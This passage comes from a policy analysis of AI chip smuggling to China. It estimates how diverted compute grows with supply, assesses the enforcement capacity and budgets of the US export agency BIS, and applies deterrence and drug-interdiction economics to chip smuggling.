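These delays apply to the yearly flow. The accumulated stock responds slightly less, because better enforcement can't remove chips that are already in China. If the share had halved at the start of 2026, the stock at the end of 2028 would be 6.5 million H100e instead of 12.4 million. Without the reform, the stock would have reached 6.5 million about eight months earlier.

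The delay is also a one-time gain. An agency that halves the share must keep it there to preserve the nine-month delay, and must halve it again to gain another nine months. Holding the yearly amount at 480,000 H100e would require cutting the share by a factor of 2.5 every year, from 4% in 2025 to 1.6% in 2026, 0.64% in 2027 and 0.26% in 2028.

Enforcement gains even less time if the concern is the capacity to run AI agents. If diverted agent capacity kept growing at the rate that Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives for the world total, halving the diverted share would delay any given level of diverted capacity by only about five and a half months.

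By the same arithmetic, enforcement does some good even when it only slows smugglers down. At g = 2.5, a six-month delay to every shipment reduces the smuggled compute available on any given date by 37%, even if every chip eventually arrives. Installation delays have a similar effect on legal buyers. Epoch AI calculates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, only about 16 million were running by then if chips take three months to install, and only about 12 million if they take six. Longer routes, more middlemen and occasional investigations can therefore reduce the stock of smuggled chips in use even if authorities seize none.

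### The fraction stays the same

The amount of smuggled compute multiplies, but its fraction of world compute hardly changes. If 2025 sales were 12 million H100e and grew 2.5-fold a year, the world stock would reach about 310 million H100e by the end of 2028. The 12.4 million H100e smuggled by then would be 4% of that, compared with 3.3% at the end of 2025. The fraction rises a little only because smugglers took a smaller share before 2025. For every H100e smuggled in 2028, buyers elsewhere would get 24, the same as in 2025.

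Smuggled compute could even shrink relative to what the leading American companies have. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At the end of 2025, the smuggled stock equaled 39% of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI kept that pace through 2028, it would have about 109 million H100e, and the smuggled stock would equal 11% of that. Three more years of fourfold growth is a strong assumption, since OpenAI alone would then be using about a third of the world's compute. But the comparison shows how much the growth argument depends on premise 4, that the absolute amount of diverted compute is what matters.

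### What could slow the growth in supply

Demand is unlikely to limit growth soon. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Production, electricity and money are more plausible constraints.

The main bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that four large chip designers used more than 90% of the world supply of both, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor manufacturing. AI companies can still take processor capacity from makers of phones and other products, but there is little memory or packaging capacity left to take, so growth depends on new factories.

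TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, based on the midpoints of the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. Compute can keep growing 2.5-fold a year if capacity grows only 1.6-fold a year, assuming that each chip needs the same amount of packaging and that performance per chip also keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Capacity would have to grow faster if chips get larger, because larger chips need more packaging. So packaging may well slow the growth in compute, but there is no sign in the recent figures that it will stop it.

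Electricity is a similar case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100e and their power draw at over 10 gigawatts, and the rest of a data center roughly doubles that. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. With compute sales growing 2.5-fold annually, the power needed for each year's new chips would still grow about 1.8-fold, so new chips in 2028 would need almost six times as much power as those sold in 2025.

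Money may run short before either of these. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. In June, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle's capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

How much more they would have to spend depends on how fast compute per dollar improves. It has historically improved about 30% a year, but the sales data above imply about 60% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. At those rates, spending would have to grow between 1.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year to keep compute growing 2.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach between $2.4 trillion and $3.7 trillion in 2028. That would be hard to finance unless AI was already adding a great deal to economic growth.

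A halt in spending growth would slow diversion without stopping it. Suppose supply grows 2.5-fold in 2026 and spending then stays flat, so that compute sales grow by only 30% a year as chips improve. With a constant share, smugglers would still have moved about 5.4 million H100e by the end of 2028, eight times the total at the end of 2025. But enforcement would achieve much more at the slower growth rate, because halving the share would offset 2.6 years of supply growth instead of nine months. If growth stayed that slow, the retirement of four-year-old chips would also eventually remove about a third of the smuggled stock.

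## Enforcement capacity and what happens when cases outgrow it

The stronger version of premise 2 is that the diverted share of supply rises because enforcement grows more slowly than the market. Whether this happens depends on enforcement capacity, the amount of work that an agency's staff, its data systems and the courts can complete in a year. The scarcest of the three sets the limit, so extra agents won't help much if they investigate the wrong buyers because of poor data, or if prosecutors have no time for the agents' cases.

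### How fast BIS has grown

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS grew from 403 funded positions to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. Its funding roughly doubled, or rose by about half after inflation. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to a new office that protects American communications technology and vehicles from foreign adversaries. Enforcement staff grew from 171 to 247.

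The enforcement unit's growth has since sped up. Its budget for fiscal 2025 was $87 million, according to testimony by the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement (Peters, 2026). The head of BIS told Congress in July that the unit had $122 million in fiscal 2026 and needed $301 million for 2027. According to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the money would raise the unit's staff from 299 to 669 and its officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65.

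The table compares past increases with growth in the market. The 2024 budget figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), and the number of end-use checks for 2025 comes from its *Annual Report to Congress*.

| Measure | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| BIS enforcement staff | 171 to 247, fiscal 2013–2024 | 3% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 to 1,840, fiscal 2013–2025 | 5% |
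| BIS enforcement budget | $86 million to $122 million, fiscal 2024–2026 | 19% |
| Number of AI chips sold | if compute per chip grows 1.6-fold a year | about 60% |
| Compute sold | 2.5-fold a year | 150% |

The 2027 request would multiply the enforcement budget by about 2.5. The supply of compute grows by the same factor each year, so even if Congress granted the full amount, the increase would match only about one year of growth. The comparison is better for staff and chips, since a 2.2-fold increase in staff would match about 1.7 years of growth in the number of chips.

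Congress may well grant BIS less than it requests. For fiscal 2026, BIS asked for $106 million and 226 positions for enforcement on top of 2024 levels, and received about a third of the extra money and a quarter of the extra positions. For 2027, it wants $450 million and 1,077 positions for the whole agency, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The agency's total for 2026 was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

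The Senate's draft bill would provide most of that increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) would give BIS $414.2 million, of which $94 million has no expiry date. The bill sets a single sum for all of BIS, so it doesn't specify how much would go to enforcement.

It is also a long way from becoming law. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text on November 12 as a draft for its members to amend. The government is running on a stopgap that expires on December 11, and the most likely next step is another stopgap, according to Trapnell (2026), with proposed end dates in February and March. Since stopgaps generally keep agencies at existing funding levels, BIS may operate on its 2026 budget for about half of fiscal 2027.

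BIS may not receive even the money Congress has granted it. In March 2025, the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS, about a tenth of its budget, according to senators quoted in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. BIS officials told GAO that this kind of volatility discouraged them from planning beyond the next annual request. GAO found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan and couldn't document how it chose the number of positions it requested.

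New agents may also need months or longer to learn the regulations well enough to carry out an investigation, according to Gregory Dunlap, who used to run BIS's Los Angeles field office, in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*. By the time recruits funded in 2027 are fully productive, chip supply may have more than doubled again.

### Where the capacity goes

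BIS enforces export controls on far more than chips. Its list of convictions for fiscal 2025 includes people who sent firearms and drones to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a machine tool to Russia. The November rule on remote access, which the law firm Wiley summarizes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), has added to its workload.

This breadth gives BIS some room to shift effort toward chips, which Dunlap already described as its highest priority in mid-2025. If chips took up a tenth of agents' time, BIS could multiply its effort on them by 2.5 without new money by raising that share to a quarter. A second 2.5-fold increase would mean neglecting most other cases, and a third would need more agents than the unit has.

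BIS agents already have heavy caseloads. In its 2026 budget request, BIS reported that agents averaged 26 cases and 19 leads each, which it called far above the load at comparable agencies. According to Dunlap, most field offices have 10 to 12 agents covering several states, and complicated cases can take years. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions and 53 administrative actions in fiscal 2025, or roughly one conviction or action for every two people in the enforcement unit. At that rate, most open cases can't end in a formal penalty in any one year. BIS also issued 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232.

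Only 54 of the 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 took place before the goods were shipped. The rest came afterward, when an officer can at most discover that something is missing.

The number of post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong has varied widely. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS selected 84 exports for a check in each of fiscal 2020 and 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The 2024 figure was about one in every 10,000 exports. The near-fourfold increase in 2023 is too large for staffing to explain, so the number of officers can't have been the only limit on checks.

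BIS also wasted some of its capacity. Of the 642 checks it selected over the five years, 99 were still open when the inspector general reviewed them, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. Managers found out only through the audit, partly because the case-tracking software can't send reminders. A separate review of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), found weaknesses in how BIS chooses high-risk shipments to check. Fixing these problems would provide a one-time increase in capacity without any extra agents.

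### The unit of enforcement work

Measured by budget per chip, enforcement looks unlikely to keep up with the market. Chip designers sold about 2.7 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace over a full year, BIS's fiscal 2025 enforcement budget comes to about $8 per chip. If the budget stayed flat and chip sales grew 60% a year, the figure would fall to about $2 in 2028.

But customs officers inspect shipments, export control officers visit data centers and agents investigate companies, so BIS doesn't do its work chip by chip. When a cloud provider doubles the size of its data center, an officer still makes one visit, although counting the servers takes longer. The twelve cases in Epoch AI's database average 13,000 chips each, but the college student with six chips counts as one case, and so do the Supermicro defendants.

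A more useful unit is the smuggling channel, a working arrangement between a supplier, one or more front companies and a buyer in China. If existing channels carry more chips, BIS has no more channels to find, and each one it closes removes more compute. If market growth draws in new smugglers, the number of channels rises and BIS falls behind.

Supermicro and Megaspeed dominate Epoch AI's database of known cases, which suggests that smuggling may be concentrated enough for a small agency to cover most of it by working on a few large cases. The database may overstate this concentration, though, because prosecutors and journalists are more likely to notice large schemes. Smugglers can also split their business among several front companies, which take far less work to register than to investigate.

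### Becker's expected penalty

Most of what enforcement achieves depends on how smugglers react to the risk of punishment. In his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker proposed that people commit an offense when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. The expected penalty is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. Someone who cares only about the average penalty would therefore treat a 10% chance of a $1 million fine the same as a 1% chance of a $10 million fine. Catching offenders costs more than fining them, so this reasoning favors heavy fines and few investigators, as long as the offenders can pay.

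The maximum civil fine for an export violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to Peters. Consider a smuggler who buys servers worth V and resells them in China at a markup of M. Success brings a profit of (M − 1)V. If the authorities seize the servers and impose the maximum fine, the smuggler loses 3V. With a loss probability of p, the smuggler breaks even when

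(1 − p)(M − 1) = 3p, or p = (M − 1)/(M + 2).

Smuggling breaks even at a loss probability of 25% when the markup is 2 and 14% when the markup is 1.5. The markup depends partly on risk, because smugglers charge more to take more risk.

The maximum fine is a multiple of the transaction's value, so it grows with the market. Market growth weakens deterrence mainly by making punishment less likely.

Peters considers the maximum fine too low and points out that the law on arms exports allows up to about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction. Raising the $374,000 floor on the maximum fine to that level would make little difference to chip smuggling. At $50,000 per chip, a single eight-chip server costs about $400,000, so the maximum fine for selling one is already twice that, or $800,000. A higher multiple would matter more. If the maximum were five times the transaction's value instead of twice,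 the break-even probability at a markup of 2 would fall from 25% to 14%. Pending legislation could raise fines, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

BIS often settles for less than the maximum penalty. The engineering company Exyte reported its own violation and paid $1.5 million instead of a possible $5 million or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 enforcement agenda takes shape*. Discounts for self-reporting bring BIS cases that it might never have found.

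The bigger difficulty is that many smugglers are beyond the reach of US penalties. Selling the chips in China breaks no Chinese law, and a fine means little to a shell company without assets. A smuggler who can ignore the fine risks only the servers, so at a markup of 2, the break-even probability rises from 25% to 50%. If BIS discovers the deal after the servers have arrived, the smuggler may lose only future business. BIS can add the company to the Entity List, but its owners can set up another one.

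Investigators also depend on foreign companies for records and access. In May 2026, a specialist interviewed by the risk-data firm Kharon expected Chinese companies to become less cooperative after Beijing told businesses to ignore certain American sanctions. The specialist expected some to still cooperate to please their American and European suppliers.

Penalties work much better against people and companies with something to lose in the United States. The defendants in the Supermicro case face up to 20 years in prison, and a chip designer or server builder can't disappear and register under another name. Every diverted chip starts with a lawful seller, so penalties that make sellers more careful can reduce smuggling even if the smugglers are never punished.

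### How swamping works

In Becker's analysis, the government chooses the probability of punishment. When enforcement capacity is fixed, that probability also depends on how many other people are breaking the law. If violations rise and capacity doesn't, each violator runs less risk, which attracts more violators and reduces the risk further. Mark Kleiman, a scholar of crime policy, called this problem enforcement swamping in his 2009 book *When Brute Force Fails*.

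Economists had already built formal models of this feedback. In Raaj Sah's *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (1991), people judge the risk of punishment from what happens to others around them. A wave of crime spreads the same enforcement budget over more offenders, so people see a smaller fraction punished and stay more willing to offend for years. *The Spatial Concentration of Crime* (1996), by Richard Freeman, Jeffrey Grogger and Jon Sonstelie, applies a similar idea to cities. In their model, each additional criminal in a neighborhood makes the police less likely to arrest any of the others, so two identical neighborhoods can end up with very different crime rates.

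For chip smuggling, a simple formula for the loss probability is

p = 1 − exp(−kE/N),

where E is enforcement capacity, N is the number of active smuggling channels and k is the effectiveness of each unit of effort. The agency makes kE successful strikes a year, which land at random, so each channel receives an average of kE/N. The chance that a channel escapes all of them is exp(−kE/N). When p is small, it is roughly equal to kE/N, so doubling the number of channels nearly halves the risk. The formula treats each channel as sending one consignment a year. If a channel sends many small ones, the risk to each is lower.

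BIS can raise k as well as E. Choosing better targets for its end-use checks or following up on failed ones would do so.

The same budget can produce two stable outcomes. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the agency can make 30 successful strikes a year. Twenty committed smugglers will trade whatever the risk, and 180 opportunists will trade only if the probability of loss is below 25%, the break-even point for a markup of 2.

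| Active channels (N) | Loss probability (p) with kE = 30 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 78% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 104 | 25% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 400 | 7% |

If only the committed smugglers are active, the loss probability is 78% and no opportunist wants to join them. If all 200 channels are active, the probability is 14% and no opportunist wants to leave. Either situation can last indefinitely with the same agents, budget and fines. When fewer than about 104 channels are active, opportunists drop out until only the committed smugglers are left. Above that number, opportunists keep joining.

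A temporary increase in capacity can therefore have a permanent effect. The agency would need about 58 strikes a year to push the loss probability above 25% with all 200 channels active. Once the opportunists had left, it could go back to 30 strikes a year and still keep them out.

An agency that can't make the increase can concentrate its effort instead. Suppose it warns 80 of the 200 channels, such as those running through one country, and directs all 30 strikes at them. Their loss probability rises to 31%, so the 72 opportunists among them quit. Three strikes a year are then enough to keep the remaining eight channels at the same risk, which leaves 27 for the next group of 80. After that, the agency has 24 left for the last 40 channels. It has moved the whole market to the better outcome without any extra capacity.

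In *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), Kleiman and Beau Kilmer used game theory and simulations and also found that concentrating sanctions on one group at a time reduced the punishment needed to tip the system toward compliance. The reduction was greater when the authorities gave warning first. The method works less well if smugglers can move to a route the agency isn't watching.

Growth can also move the market from low to high smuggling. Suppose only the 20 committed smugglers are active at first, and their number grows 60% a year, as fast as the number of chips. If enforcement capacity stays fixed, their number passes the dividing line after about three and a half years, and the opportunists start smuggling too. Until then, smuggling grows no faster than the market, so a constant leakage share over a few years doesn't rule out a sudden rise later.

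The timing of a budget increase matters for the same reason. If capacity rose in line with the 2027 request, BIS could make 74 strikes a year, enough to drive the opportunists out of a market with up to 257 channels. A market that started with 200 channels and grew 60% a year would pass 257 in about six months. A stopgap budget and the time needed to train recruits could easily delay the added capacity by that long. But if the market grew through larger channels rather than more channels, the same budget would still be enough.

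### Evidence on swamping

Swamping is hard to test directly. Places with a lot of crime often have low arrest rates, but low arrest rates could cause crime as well as result from it. Errors in crime statistics can also produce this pattern. If the police record too many crimes in one city, its crime rate looks higher and its arrests per crime look lower.

The best-known experiment tested Kleiman's remedy. Probation officers in Honolulu faced so many failed drug tests and missed appointments that they let most of them go unpunished. In 2004, a judge started a program called HOPE with a small group of probationers and expanded it over time. He warned participants that every violation would lead to a few days in jail. Angela Hawken and Kleiman then evaluated the program in a randomized trial with 493 probationers. Over one year, the police arrested 21% of those in HOPE for new crimes, compared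 with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The failure rate on drug tests was 13% in HOPE and 46% in the other group. HOPE participants also served or were sentenced to 48% fewer days of incarceration, even though the program punished every violation it detected.

That is what the theory predicts when a credible threat makes frequent violations rare. But a larger trial did not reproduce the main benefit. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers at four sites in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to two groups, and reported in 2016 that the groups' rearrest rates were largely similar.

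Conditions in Honolulu were also far more favorable than those BIS faces. The court knew every probationer by name, tested them regularly and could jail them within days. BIS often doesn't know that a smuggling channel exists and may need years to bring a case. Concentrated enforcement seems more likely to work on the distributors and cloud companies that buy chips openly, because BIS can identify them in advance and threaten to cut off their supply.

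BIS's own figures allow only a crude check on whether enforcement is being swamped. Indictments rose 45%, from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds. On those figures, indictments per smuggled chip fell 13%, as we would expect if enforcement were being swamped. But that drop is much smaller than the uncertainty in the smuggling estimates, and many of the indictments had nothing to do with chips. The enforcement budget hardly changed between fiscal 2024 and 2025, so the rise in indictments shows that BIS can get more out of the same capacity, at least for a while.

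Officials describe the problem much as Kleiman does. Peters said that "Violators exploit our limited numbers by increasing their diversion activities" and by using more complex international networks. Kessler called enforcement resources "spread too thin" and said the unit should be orders of magnitude larger. Both were asking Congress for money or stronger powers at the time, and neither gave figures for how violators had responded to thin staffing. Their testimony is better evidence that agents have too much work than that smugglers take advantage of it.

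The same officials report that total civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Becker's reasoning suggests that such an increase could offset a large fall in the probability of punishment, if it applied to the people deciding whether to smuggle chips.

Of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025, $95 million came from one settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips. Without it, civil penalties would have risen only from $10 million to $13 million. In 2026, a single $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, over equipment for making chips, was more than double the previous year's total. These cases probably make large American companies more careful, including those that sell AI chips, but they are much weaker evidence of the risk that a broker in Malaysia faces.

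Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that fines would cover the cost of new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's enforcement unit brought in more than three times its $87 million budget in fiscal 2025, counting penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But revenue is a poor measure of deterrence, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect no fines.

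The delay between smuggling and discovery may be less damaging than it seems, because a single case can expose years of trade and the maximum fine grows with every transaction it uncovers. In the example with 200 active channels, each channel has a 14% chance of a successful enforcement action against it in a given year, but a 53% chance over five years. That risk should worry a server company executive who expects to have the same career in five years much more than the owner of a front company who plans to close it within a year.

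## Seizure rates and prices in drug interdiction, applied to chips

Smugglers expect to be paid for risking punishment, so enforcement can make smuggled chips more expensive even if it stops very few of them. A Chinese company with a fixed budget would then buy less compute. Economists have studied this effect mostly in the market for illegal drugs, where supply has also grown several-fold despite heavy enforcement.

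### The risks-and-prices theory

In a 1986 article, *Risks and Prices*, Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that drug dealers, who want to make money, will stay in business only if higher prices make up for the goods police seize and the risk of prison. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, compare this price increase to the extra pay that miners and deep-sea divers get for dangerous work. The higher prices lead some customers to buy less.

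In this theory, enforcement works mainly by making drugs more expensive to supply. If the police seize a third of all drugs, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that customers use. Customers still get their kilogram, but the price has to cover the half kilogram that the police took.

Caulkins and Reuter break down the American retail price of cocaine in 1990. The wholesale price in Colombia accounted for 1% of it, and seizures of drugs and assets for 8–11%. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24%, and compensation for physical danger 33%. FedEx would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same route.

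### What the markup on chips implies

Solving the earlier break-even calculation for the markup M shows how much smugglers need to charge. With probability p, a smuggler loses chips with a legal price of V and pays a penalty of f times that price. The expected revenue is (1 − p)MV and the expected cost is V + pfV. Setting the two equal gives the markup at which smuggling breaks even:

M = (1 + pf)/(1 − p).

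If smugglers compete freely, the markup should settle near this value, because a higher one would attract more smugglers and a lower one would drive some out.

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) uses a more general version of the chip formula, in which an illegal good costs (c + A + pF)/(1 − p). Here c is the cost of supplying the good legally, F is the penalty, and A is what the supplier spends to avoid detection. The chip formula leaves out A and expresses the other terms as multiples of c.

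Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If every smuggler who gets caught pays the maximum civil fine, f is 2, and those markups imply the loss probabilities of 14% to 25% calculated earlier.

That seems too high, since even a generous estimate of the seizure rate is only about 3%. Investigators also catch some smugglers after delivery, but those smugglers have already been paid for the chips. A 3% risk with f = 2 would justify a markup of 1.09, so most of the markup probably has another explanation.

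Some of the markup pays for transport, concealment, middlemen and finance, which correspond to A in Becker and colleagues' model. A given markup implies a lower probability of loss once these costs are counted, but a higher one if fines go uncollected.

| Assumption | Implied p at a markup of 1.5 | Implied p at a markup of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, no other costs | 14% | 25% |
| No fine, no other costs | 33% | 50% |
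| Maximum fine, other costs of 20% of the legal price | 9% | 20% |
| Maximum fine, other costs of 40% of the legal price | 3% | 15% |

Part of the markup may also be a scarcity rent, the extra profit that sellers earn when they can't get enough goods to satisfy demand. Almost anyone can start selling drugs, but few people can order hundreds of AI servers without raising suspicion. If access to chips limits the trade, buyers' willingness to pay sets the price, and smugglers who have access keep the difference between that price and their costs. Stronger enforcement would then reduce their profits first, and would raise the price or reduce the number of chips smuggled only once the added risk outweighed the extra profit.

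The formula also leaves out prison. For a 3% loss probability to explain the observed markups, smugglers would have to see the penalty as equivalent to losing 15 to 31 times the value of the chips. A student smuggling six chips at $25,000 each might well see prison as equivalent to losing about $2 million, which is 15 times the chips' value. At the same multiple, the penalty for the $2.5 billion Supermicro scheme would have to be equivalent to losing about $38 billion.

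A prison sentence adds less to the cost of each chip when consignments are larger, because the risk is spread over more chips. Caulkins and Reuter similarly argue that retail drug dealers earn most of the trade's income because they spread their risks over far fewer grams than importers do. If the chip market grows through larger shipments, the threat of prison per chip will weaken even if the risk of being caught stays the same. Fines don't have this problem, because the maximum rises with the value of the deal.

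### What enforcement did to drug prices

The American experience with drug enforcement is discouraging. Caulkins and Reuter consider it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985. Yet the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by three-quarters over the same period.

The early part of this decline looks like enforcement swamping. Cocaine sales may have grown even faster than the number of imprisoned sellers in the early 1980s, so each seller may have faced less risk in 1985 than in 1981. But swamping can't explain the later decline, when the market had stopped growing and imprisonment was still rising. Other changes, such as more efficient smuggling, must have outweighed the added risk.

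Prices might have fallen even further with less enforcement. Kuziemko and Levitt (2004), in *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*, tested this by examining whether cocaine prices rose in American states where drug arrests or imprisonment increased between 1983 and 1996. They took prices from undercover purchases by federal agents and controlled for permanent differences between states and for nationwide changes.

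Kuziemko and Levitt found that an increase of 280 drug arrests per 100,000 residents a year was associated with a 12–22% higher cocaine price. The share of arrests that led to prison had no statistically significant effect on price. Overall, they estimated that tougher enforcement between 1985 and 1996 made cocaine only 5–15% more expensive, even though the number of drug arrests leading to prison, per resident, roughly tripled on their average figures.

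Even this effect is uncertain. The undercover purchases weren't a random sample, and the records contain obvious errors. Arrests can also rise because a local drug market is growing, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* They concluded that prohibition raises prices far above those of a legal market, but found little evidence that increasing the risk of arrest, imprisonment or seizure raises them further. The studies were few, and all had substantial problems. Vanda Felbab-Brown points out in Brookings' *Calibrating law enforcement and its purpose* that this finding does not justify having no enforcement at all.

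Export controls keep Nvidia from selling its best chips openly in China and make smugglers use shell companies and indirect routes. Both effects would remain if BIS stopped growing. If the chip market responds to enforcement as drug markets do, doubling the enforcement budget would raise the price of smuggled chips much less than introducing the controls did.

Enforcement can cause a shortage. In 2006, Colombia shifted its effort from destroying coca crops to intercepting shipments and destroying cocaine laboratories. According to *Scarcity without Leviathan*, a Cato Institute summary of research by Juan Camilo Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo, annual seizures in Colombia rose from 127 to 203 tons between 2006 and 2009, while the country's net supply of cocaine fell from 522 to 200 tons. The American retail price rose from about $135 to $185 per pure gram.

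The extra 76 tons of seizures were less than a quarter of the 322-ton drop in supply, so the destruction of laboratories or other causes must have accounted for much of the fall. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo used month-to-month changes in Colombian seizures, which should be unrelated to most other causes of Mexican violence, to measure the effect on violence in Mexico. They estimated that the cocaine shortage explained 10–14% of the increase in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009, because it gave cartels more money to fight over.

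The Colombian case also gives evidence of how smugglers' costs reach the final customer. In what Caulkins and Reuter call the additive model, a $28 increase in the wholesale price of a gram raises its retail price by about $28. In the multiplicative model, retail prices rise by the same percentage as wholesale prices. The American wholesale price per gram, for quantities of 10 to 50 grams, rose from $40 to $68, or 70%. The retail price rose by $50, more than the additive model predicts but much less than the multiplicative model's prediction of about $95.

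The choice of model matters for cocaine because its import price is a small part of what users pay. Under the additive model, importers' prices would have to rise about fivefold to double the retail price. But for chips sold at a markup of 1.5 or 2, the legal purchase price makes up at least half of what the Chinese buyer pays, so a large increase in the smuggler's costs would raise the final price substantially under either model.

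The timing of enforcement may matter more than the amount. Caulkins and Reuter argue that a drug market can have two stable sizes, like the market with 20 or 200 smuggling channels in the example above. They think enforcement can keep a small market from becoming a mass market, though this is hard to prove. They found no case of enforcement shrinking an established mass market back to a small one. Once chip smuggling has become widespread, a temporary surge of enforcement may therefore be much less likely to have a permanent effect than the simple model implies.

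### When higher prices enrich smugglers

How much a price increase reduces sales depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. Becker and colleagues put it at about −0.5 for drugs, so a 10% price increase reduces consumption by about 5%. Kuziemko and Levitt cite estimates for hard drugs ranging from −0.2 to −1.8.

If demand is inelastic (an elasticity between 0 and −1), buyers spend more in total when the price rises. Becker and colleagues show that stronger enforcement then draws more resources into smuggling, even as it reduces consumption. Smugglers who avoid punishment also make larger profits, because the price has to make up for the losses of those who get caught. In Castillo and Kronick's model, interdiction that raises traffickers' profits also increases violence. Chip smugglers seem more likely to spend the money on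 concealment and bribes than on violence.

The table shows what would happen if enforcement doubled the price of smuggled chips, for several possible elasticities.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in smuggled compute | Change in smugglers' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −29% | +41% |
| −1 | −50% | none |
| −1.5 | −65% | −29% |
| −2 | −75% | −50% |

Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for smuggled chips. It is probably higher in absolute terms than for drugs, because a Chinese company can rent foreign chips, buy Huawei's or apply for H200s instead. But companies would replace some of the lost chips in these ways, so China's total compute would fall by less than the drop in smuggled compute.

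Improvements in chips also erode the effect of a higher markup. If enforcement doubled the markup, smuggled compute would fall back to its earlier price in 2.6 years at the historical 30% annual improvement in compute per dollar, or in about 1.5 years at the more recent rate of 60%.

To keep the price of smuggled compute from falling, enforcement would have to raise the markup every year. If the markup starts at 2 and chips improve by 30% a year, it would need to reach 4.4 after three years. With f = 2, the loss probability would have to rise from 25% to 53%. If enforcement only held the risk steady, Chinese buyers would get more compute for the same money every year.

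### Why seizures can rise along with supply

UN drug statistics show how misleading seizure figures can be in a growing market. According to a UN summary on ReliefWeb, producers made 3,708 tons of cocaine in 2023, about a third more than the year before. Authorities worldwide seized a record 2,275 tons, up 68% since 2019. *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), from the UN information office UNRIC, puts the latest estimate of output at 4,000 tons, more than four times that of ten years earlier.

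The 2023 figures look even more striking when compared with those for 1996. Kuziemko and Levitt cite US government estimates that 700 tons were produced and just over 200 tons seized that year.

| Cocaine worldwide | 1996 | 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 700 tons | 3,708 tons | 5.3-fold |
| Seizures | 200 tons | 2,275 tons | 11-fold |
| Seizures divided by production | 29% | 61% | 2.1-fold |
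| Production minus seizures | 500 tons | 1,433 tons | 2.9-fold |

The seizure rate, the usual measure of enforcement, rose so much that the share of cocaine escaping seizure fell by almost half, yet the amount that escaped nearly tripled. The argument from market growth predicts the same result for chips.

The comparison is rough because different organizations produced the two sets of estimates. In addition, the UN counts production as pure cocaine, while seized cocaine often contains other substances. The true seizure rate in 2023 was probably below 61%, so more than 1,433 tons may have reached the market.

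Some of the growth in production may also be a response to seizures. *A budding science of illegal markets* (Caulkins 2026) defines production as consumption plus seizures. If traffickers expect to lose more, they can produce more to make up for it. Chip smugglers can't make their own chips, but they can try to buy extra ones to replace those they lose.

Seizures can even rise because a trade is collapsing. Chloé Carpentier, head of research at the UN drug office, gave an example at the launch of this year's *World Drug Report*, according to CND Blog's *CND Chair's Special Event to commemorate the International Day against Drug Abuse* (2026). After the Syrian government fell in late 2024, the new authorities disrupted the manufacture of the stimulant captagon, and seizures soared because traffickers tried to sell off their stocks.

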